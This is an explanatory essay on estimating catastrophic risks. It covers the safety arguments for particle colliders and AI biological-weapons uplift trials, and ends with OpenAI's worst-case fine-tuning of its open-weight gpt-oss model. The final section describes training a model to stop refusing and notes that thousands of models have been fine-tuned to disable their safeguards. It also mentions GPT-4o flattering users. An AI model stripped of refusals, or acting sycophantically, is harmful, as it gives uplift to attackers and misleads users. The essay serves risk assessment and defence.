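In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The problem is worst for vacuum decay, which would reach us at the same moment as any sign of it. They instead used the ages of planets and the Earth's fairly late formation to set new bounds: at most one natural catastrophe of this kind in a billion years, and at most 10⁻¹² a year caused by accelerators.

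The correction may also be flawed. Kent's reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, disputed both steps. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given period does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate. The second figure assumes that natural triggers are at least 1,000 times as frequent as artificial ones, but the Brookhaven review's most pessimistic assumptions support only a factor of ten.

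### Black holes at the LHC

In 1999, Wilczek dismissed the risk that a collider would make a black hole, because gravity between colliding particles seemed far too weak. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. In some theories, space has extra dimensions, and gravity could become strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate immediately by Hawking radiation, but no experiment had detected that radiation.

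Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on the Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programs. However, black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made in a collider, and a fast black hole without electric charge would pass straight through the planet. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore combined several arguments for the collider's safety.

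They first gave several arguments that such black holes decay almost instantly. Even if they did not decay, most would start with an electric charge, so ordinary matter would slow them. Those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. For the LHC to be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating, although the two processes rely on similar quantum principles.

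Giddings and Mangano then supposed that even this was possible. If extra dimensions strengthen gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometers, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow dangerous. If the strengthening extends beyond about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, which are very dense dead stars, long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, leaving no dangerous case between them. Where the physics was uncertain, they assumed the worst case, which was the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars. They gave no probability but concluded there was no significant risk.

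### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should make of such conclusions. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument can only supply P(X|A), and the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

This calculation has the same form as the earlier split by deployment setting. Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the probability, making the total about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the report had estimated 10%, the same correction would hardly change the estimate.

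To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retract | 0.006% |
| The same, if all journals got the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% (modeled) |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
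| Spreadsheets in real use | about 88% |

None of these error rates comes from work that closely resembles a physics safety report. Many of the errors are trivial, and physicists may be more careful than people filling in drug charts. But journals retract only papers with serious flaws that somebody has noticed. Ord and colleagues judged 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

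### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can go wrong at three levels. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model says which bodies to include and what their masses, positions and speeds are, and the calculation works out the paths. If T, M and C mean that the theory and model are adequate for the question and that the calculation is correct, then

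P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

assuming that slips in the calculation are independent of the rest. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure at each level, the argument as a whole fails about 3 times in 1,000.

Calculation errors are the most familiar kind. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For years, Kent's critique of the RHIC bounds mistakenly gave the Brookhaven review's weakest bound as twice its actual value.

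The paper's example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

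Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which is less than a hundredth of its actual age. He had left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

The Reactor Safety Study openly excluded sabotage, so readers could ask for a separate bound on it. The Castle Bravo designers could not disclose their omission because they did not know that anything important was missing. Pessimistic assumptions would not necessarily have helped, because a cautious value for one process doesn't cover another that the model leaves out. The best available evidence about unrecognized omissions is how often similar arguments have failed.

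### From a flawed argument to a dangerous collider

The supernova bound takes about 30 steps to derive. Ord and colleagues noted that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is over a million times the annual risk that the bound allows. If nothing more is known about P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails, it could be as high as 1, so the argument can't by itself support a bound below 0.3%. The actual risk may be lower, but a tighter bound requires a reason to think that disaster is unlikely even if the argument fails.

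A flaw in a safety argument often gives little reason to think the danger is greater. If someone finds an algebra mistake in a proof that a new toaster cannot destroy the world, the toaster is no more dangerous than before. When string theorists weakened the 1999 argument against black hole production, the cosmic-ray evidence remained. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that the unusual assumptions needed to invalidate their empirical bounds would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely at RHIC.

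For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backward from a limit on acceptable harm. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, P(X|not A) × P(not A) has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even with P(not A) as low as 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and wanted further analysis before the LHC went ahead. They called the numbers illustrative. The 0.15% is the upper limit that someone defending the LHC has to establish, not an estimate of the danger. A physicist could reasonably reply that most conceivable flaws in the safety case would leave the collider harmless.

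One objection is that unknown errors could just as well make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues answered that when P(X|A) is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. They also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the method is right raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

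Critics of colliders also make mistakes. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described black holes that the white-dwarf argument would not rule out and that would emit dangerous amounts of radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had applied a formula for ordinary four-dimensional gravity where it does not hold. They estimated the radiated power at about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than Plaga's figure. Plaga maintained that the disagreement came from different assumptions, and that the earlier safety analyses had excluded plausible kinds of black hole without explanation.

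### Several arguments at once

A second argument for safety helps because the conclusion loses its support only if both arguments fail. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. But as with the three control rods, the chance is much higher if a single mistake can affect all of them. Kent warned that the theoretical and empirical cases for RHIC's safety were not independent, because the empirical bounds also relied on theory.

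Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for ordering their arguments so that each applies if the one before it fails. The dependence between the first two arguments may even strengthen the case. If physicists are wrong that black holes evaporate, they are probably also wrong that black holes lose their charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped in the Earth or the Sun. However, all the arguments rely on some of the same physics, and the same two people did the calculations, so independent checks would add some assurance.

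### Very small numbers

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to Mangano's statement, in a talk at Oxford, that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure could be right for P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound. Adopting it as the overall probability would also require P(X|not A) × P(not A) to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no record of past scientific arguments could show that.

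Some small probabilities are still well supported. A lottery company can say that a given ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, even though its staff might have made a mistake or someone might have rigged the draw. There is usually no reason to think that either would favor that ticket, so P(X|not A) is also about 1 in 10 million. A collider has no comparable symmetry, so physicists have to use other knowledge of nature to argue that P(X|not A) is small.

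## Trials of AI help with biological weapons planning

The collider estimates rest on arguments because nobody could safely run the experiment, but AI researchers can test part of their problem experimentally. They ask volunteers to plan a biological attack, or to do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of one, and give only some of them an AI model. The difference between the groups' results measures the model's uplift, which is how much better people do with it than with other resources.

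*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the basic design. Novices attempt the main steps of a simulated threat, and researchers measure how much access to a model raises their success rate. Some trials instead recruit biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience. The control group can usually search the internet, and the other group gets the model as well. Both groups have the same deadline, which has ranged from a few hours to eight weeks. Experts then grade written plans against a rubric listing what a sound plan would contain, ideally without knowing who had the model.

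A rubric may also list critical failures, which are mistakes any one of which would ruin the project. A plan that makes one of these mistakes can earn most of the points and still be useless.

### Anthropic's two-day trial

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which had the internet but not Claude, scored 25%. People using Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times the control score. People using Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the control score. Every participant using Opus 4 made critical failures.

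Anthropic had set 2.8 times the control score as the level that would call for its stricter protections, known as ASL-3. The control score was 25%, so the threshold was 70%. The score with Opus 4 was 63%, but its 13-point margin of error reaches 76%, so the trial can't establish that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic said it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for the stricter protections and applied them to Opus 4.

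A ratio threshold also depends heavily on the control group. If the controls had scored 36% instead of 25%, no model could have reached 2.8 times their score, because even a perfect score would be only 2.78 times as high. A ratio of rubric scores also doesn't measure the ratio of success rates, because plans can earn points even if every one of them would fail.

### The first studies, in 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 found little or no uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, reports on an exercise in which teams played malicious groups planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). According to RAND, the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.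 DailyAI reported that the chatbot teams' plans were marginally less viable than the others, and that no team produced a workable plan. Christopher Mouton, the lead author, said that later models might close the knowledge gap.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4, and the biologists were given a version that answered dangerous questions. Each person worked alone on five written tasks in a session of up to five hours. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

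Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced gaps of that size. But this result depended partly on how many things OpenAI had measured. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that a gap will appear by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. If OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, the gap would have counted as significant. The company pointed out that standard methods mainly limit false alarms, whereas in a test for danger, missing a real effect may do much more harm.

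OpenAI thought its unrestricted model, larger sample and different tasks might explain why it saw a hint of uplift and RAND did not. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three. He considered both studies too limited to be conclusive.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Planning an attack on paper leaves out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested some of that work. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,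 without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which five of the 76 controls (6.6%) and four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) achieved. The models seem to have helped more with partial progress. On the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

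Results on computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of written and coding problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase, which is still large. On two virology tests, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

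### Why a null result is not a bound

In Active Site's main result, the success rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter, having no effect, or multiplying it by 2.6, so the result does not show that models do not help. At the control group's rate of 6.6%, the top of the interval would mean about 17% of novices succeeding.

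A significance test shows only whether the results would be surprising if the model made no difference. Small trials rarely produce results that surprising, so they often miss real effects. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while a panel of experts and forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the core tasks.

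The top of the interval is a rough upper bound. For participants, tasks and models like these, success was probably no more than 2.6 times as likely with a model as without one. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold increase on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper ends match by coincidence. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Yearly risk also depends on how many people try and how likely they are to succeed without help, so a limit on the ratio does not by itself limit yearly risk.

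When every participant in a trial fails, the result is reassuring only if the trial is large. In a later Anthropic trial, none of the 12 people using the company's newest model wrote a complete protocol. The calculation used for years without a catastrophe gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the true success rate.

### Trained biologists and teams

That trial comes from the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026. PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure, which graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. The results were:

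| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

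All these people worked without an expert to advise them. Anthropic also had specialists in biological defense try the same kind of exercise, and they consistently built largely feasible scenarios. A group that includes such a specialist might avoid the mistakes that made the other plans unworkable. The model's uplift would not necessarily be larger for this group, since Anthropic says that experts can find credible routes anyway. But a risk estimate that assumes no expert takes part will be too low for groups that have one.

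Anthropic partly lifted this assumption in June 2026 when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Each of five teams had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, although every plan still had critical gaps. The team format and the model were both new, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

A second exercise, on a defensive problem in plant disease, paired six biologists, three of them specialists in the relevant field, with experts in using the model. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the pairs had done in 16 hours what would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

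Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. This is another null result, this time from six pairs. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, so the outcome would not be unusual, but the exercise could also have missed a moderate advantage for specialists. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measurement. Still, the exercise gives a reason to doubt that results for people working alone apply to people with help.

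### What the trials held fixed

Each trial fixed the conditions under which its participants worked:

| Trial | People and helpers | Laboratory and tools | Time and practice with the model | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Teams of three | Written plans | Much longer than OpenAI's sessions | Chatbots of the time |
| OpenAI | Biologists and students, working alone | Written answers; no browsing or data tools for the model | Up to 5 hours; short training | GPT-4 |
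| Anthropic, two-day trial | Skills not given in the Risk Report's summary | Written plans | 2 days | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, barred from contacting anyone for help | Equipped laboratory with materials; no specialized biology models | 156 hours over 8 weeks; 4 hours' training | Mid-2025 models, with new releases added |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, some able to program | Computer tasks only | Up to 13 hours; some had tested models before | Several mid-2025 models |
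| Anthropic, protocol trial | PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise | Written protocols; search and research tools | 16 hours over 3 or 4 days | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Three-person teams with an operations expert | Written plans; search and research tools | One skilled model user per team | An early version of Mythos 5 |

Several of these choices, including time limits, probably pushed measured uplift below what a determined attacker could get. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the model group's scores rose over time on most problem sets while the control group's barely moved, so a shorter deadline would have hidden part of the gap. OpenAI acknowledged that browsing and data tools could have made GPT-4 more useful. Hong and colleagues said that newer systems built for biology could also be more useful than those tested, since they make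 fewer errors in the kind of analysis that many of their participants failed at.

Lack of practice with the models also matters. On one of Zhang's molecular biology tests, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with model assistance scored 25%. The novices would have done better by copying that model's answers. Using the models more does not necessarily mean using them well, though. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

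Other choices raised the measured uplift. Most trials removed some or all safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. (Zhang's participants used ordinary models, but about 90% of the participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.) Written tasks test the part of the work where models are strongest. Active Site barred both groups from posting questions online or messaging anyone, which probably hurt the control group more, since the other group could ask a chatbot. Active Site also supplied a working laboratory and the materials. A real attacker who couldn't get those would fail with or without good advice.

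A condition shared by both groups can remove the gap between them. On one of Zhang's virology tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the controls scored 58%, compared with 53% for participants with access to models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model would have helped most with finding the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

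### Do skill and materials limit attackers anyway?

Many biologists respond to the planning trials by arguing that plans were never the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. An attacker would also have to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, which, according to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

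The Active Site trial gives this reply some support. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even with equipment, materials and eight weeks of paid time. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone. OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were already easy to get online. Since bioterrorism has still remained rare, OpenAI concluded that access to laboratories or expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck.

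Attacks may also be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, a point David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, makes in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. An AI model that gave people the necessary skill would not change much if few have the motive, but it could change a great deal if more have the motive and lack only the skill. We can't tell from the historical record which is the case.

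Other evidence suggests that the skill barrier is lower than it looks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, that "tacit knowledge" covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. Expert judgment takes years to acquire, but a novice can learn many basic techniques in days or weeks, and they say the simplest route to misuse requires only the basics. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly competition in biological engineering. Most of these people had teachers, so they are weaker evidence about someone learning alone. However, Active Site's controls had no teachers, and more than half of them succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies so much on tacit knowledge.

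In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials, which could be done entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials and only 12 finished the task, so it seemed that most had failed at the laboratory bench. The notebooks showed, however, that 27 of the 60 people who had requested any materials were using the wrong ones by their last attempt, often after bad advice from a model. Four more had chosen an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

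The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Bench skill still mattered, since 17 of them failed even with the right materials and method. But some of the apparent human limits were limits of mid-2025 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

If tacit skill and materials are the real barrier, an estimate that relies on that barrier assumes the attacker can't get them from someone else. A skilled accomplice would supply what a chatbot lacks. OpenAI also said that the spread of cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could change the risk.

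### Carrying a result over to a newer model

Anthropic did not repeat its two-day trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the Risk Report. It listed Opus 4's result under Opus 4.6 and noted the substitution. It said it reserves these expensive trials for less capable models, where the result can decide which protections a model needs. Since Opus 4, it has required the stricter protections for every model at least as capable as that one.

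That is a sensible way to choose protections, but it means the strongest models have the oldest trial evidence. The 2.53 figure does not bound uplift from Opus 4.6 and is probably closer to a lower estimate, because the newer model is generally more capable. In the protocol trial, however, the Opus 4.6 group made more critical failures on average than the Opus 4.5 group. This may not reflect a real difference between the models, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

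Extrapolating from average scores is also risky, because an attack needs a plan with no critical failures. As an illustration, if each of the 18 possible failures in the protocol trial were equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 3,700 would have none at the Opus 4.6 group's average of 6.6 failures, about 1 in 140 at the Mythos Preview group's 4.3, and about 1 in 7 at Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which would change these numbers, and a flawless protocol still needs someone able to carry it out. But a modest improvement in the average can make a flawless protocol many times more likely, even while every participant in a small trial continues to fail.

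## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, its open-weight model

Participants in the planning trials used models as the developers had trained them, usually with the safeguards removed. Outsiders can get little more than that from a model that runs only on its developer's computers. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train them further.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the safety tests for several open-weight releases measured how often the model did so. But a little more training can undo those refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users can also switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and the developer can't fix copies that people have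 already downloaded. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done if the weights had been on other people's computers.

A refusal rate measured on the released model applies only while the weights are unchanged, and any user can change them. Because the refusal test doesn't cover fine-tuning, even a rate of 100% puts no limit on what a retrained copy would do.

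### How OpenAI played the attacker

OpenAI tried to measure this pathway before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology version got extra training in biology and in using a web browser. The cybersecurity version was trained on "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system or cracking a code to find a hidden string. It worked as an agent, running commands and reading the results, and the researchers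 blocked websites that carried the solutions.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI's safety framework calls a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged that o3, one of its closed models, was below this level, and it was already treating another, ChatGPT agent, as High. The researchers compared their biology version with o3 and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

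The framework also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. The researchers did no special fine-tuning for this because they thought gpt-oss was far below the High level and that incremental training was unlikely to change that.

### Results by test

These are the biology scores that Wallace and colleagues report, in percent:

| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Fully fine-tuned | o3 | Best rival open model | Experts |
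|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | within about a point of the fine-tuned model | 74.6 | 80 |
| Long answers on stages of an attack | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

The second row shows how misleading a test of the released model can be. That model refused the questions and scored zero. Removing the refusals, which was the simplest step, raised the score to 62.5%, three times the experts' score. Browsing and biology training together added another nine points. Across the four tests, biology training added only 0.3 to 4.6 points to the scores of the model with refusals removed and browsing enabled.

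Scores on the two protocol tests hardly changed, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for this weakness. The expert baselines for these tests are demanding, but the fine-tuned model also scored well below the median expert, who got 42% on the published protocols.

SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 overall, and its work less deep. "Below o3" is a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests, but SecureBio's scores alone suggest that the two are about equal.

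Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's performance on cybersecurity tasks. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing gave useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the model's failures were more general, such as managing its time badly or dropping a promising approach too early.

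The researchers also tried other ways of raising the cybersecurity scores, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching public code offline, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### What the result bounds

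OpenAI concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss was still less capable than o3, and therefore below the High capability threshold. It also concluded that the model added little to what other open-weight models already offered. The first conclusion is about absolute ability and the second is about marginal ability.

A test like this gives only a lower bound on how capable the model can be made, since someone else may make a better version than any of OpenAI's. Treating the score as an upper bound assumes that no attacker will do noticeably better than OpenAI did.

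In August 2025 that premise was fairly plausible. The researchers used OpenAI's best in-house training methods, and few attackers had anything comparable. In cybersecurity, several different approaches reached about the same level of performance, which suggests that the researchers could not have raised it much further with the tools they had. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum.

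The step from "below o3" to "below High" is harder for an outsider to check. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement, noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The case for "below High" therefore depended heavily on the fourth, a test on published lab protocols, where gpt-oss scored 28% and experts scored 54%. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not share them, so readers cannot tell what score would have changed the decision.

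METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and nobody asked it to judge whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

The study also bounds only test scores and, like the uplift trials, doesn't estimate how many people would attempt an attack. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. That may well be right, but the conclusion goes beyond test scores.

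### What stayed fixed

Compared with a test of the released model, the study removed one big deployment assumption. It kept several others:

- The attacker had a large budget and OpenAI's methods, but the training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, the cybersecurity data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The tools were basic ones from mid-2025, a browser and a command line. The researchers said that specialist software, or a setup in which agents delegate parts of a task to each other, could raise the scores.
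- One attacker worked alone on one model. Nobody combined gpt-oss with other models or built on somebody else's retrained copy.
- The rival models were those available in the summer of 2025.

The third assumption seems the least realistic for open weights, because people share the models they modify. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker without the start-up's money or skill could then start from that version. OpenAI's threat model left this case out. It also left out pairing gpt-oss with a second model that can read images, an ability that matters in laboratory work and that gpt-oss lacks.

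It is also unclear how much an attacker could gain by further training gpt-oss on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. OpenAI's one piece of indirect evidence was that its closed model o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much of some biology data, scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology once the refusals were gone. Restoring the data might therefore not help an attacker much, but that would also mean the filtering had not made the model much safer. Casper and colleagues point out that other teams have had more success with filtering, so the result may depend on how OpenAI did it.

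### How the two claims age

Releasing gpt-oss adds to the capability available to attackers only if the best retrained version outperforms the best rival open-weight model, and only by the amount of that lead. Published weights stay in circulation, so the best available rival never gets worse. If the best retrained gpt-oss doesn't improve, its lead cannot grow, and it falls to zero when a rival matches or beats it.

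The case for releasing gpt-oss got stronger during OpenAI's study, although the model had become no safer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

The biology comparison was also biased against gpt-oss, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. They therefore probably underestimated B and overestimated the margin, which makes the marginal claim fairly solid for biology. In cybersecurity they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study has no direct evidence about what gpt-oss added beyond other open models.

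Comparing scores also leaves out part of the risk that gpt-oss adds beyond other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that two models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain; gpt-oss-120b has had more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. If somebody builds a stronger model from gpt-oss, comparing the two would put gpt-oss's added risk at zero, even though the stronger model's capabilities come partly from gpt-oss.

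Small margins can also add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and the best open-weight model scores 40 (both numbers are invented). If each new release beats the last by three points, the seventh will score 61, yet each developer can truthfully say that its model added very little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

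The absolute claim about gpt-oss, by contrast, becomes less reliable over time. The weights are fixed, but G can change because an attacker in 2027 can use whatever training methods and tools exist by then. Casper and colleagues note that fairly simple additions have sometimes raised a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. A bound from August 2025 needs an expiry date or an allowance for such improvements, and the study includes neither.

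Open-weight models as a group have probably become much more capable in absolute terms since the study. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that they trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, so that lag would put open-weight models at a similar level between January and July 2026. This is a rough extrapolation from general ability, and the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

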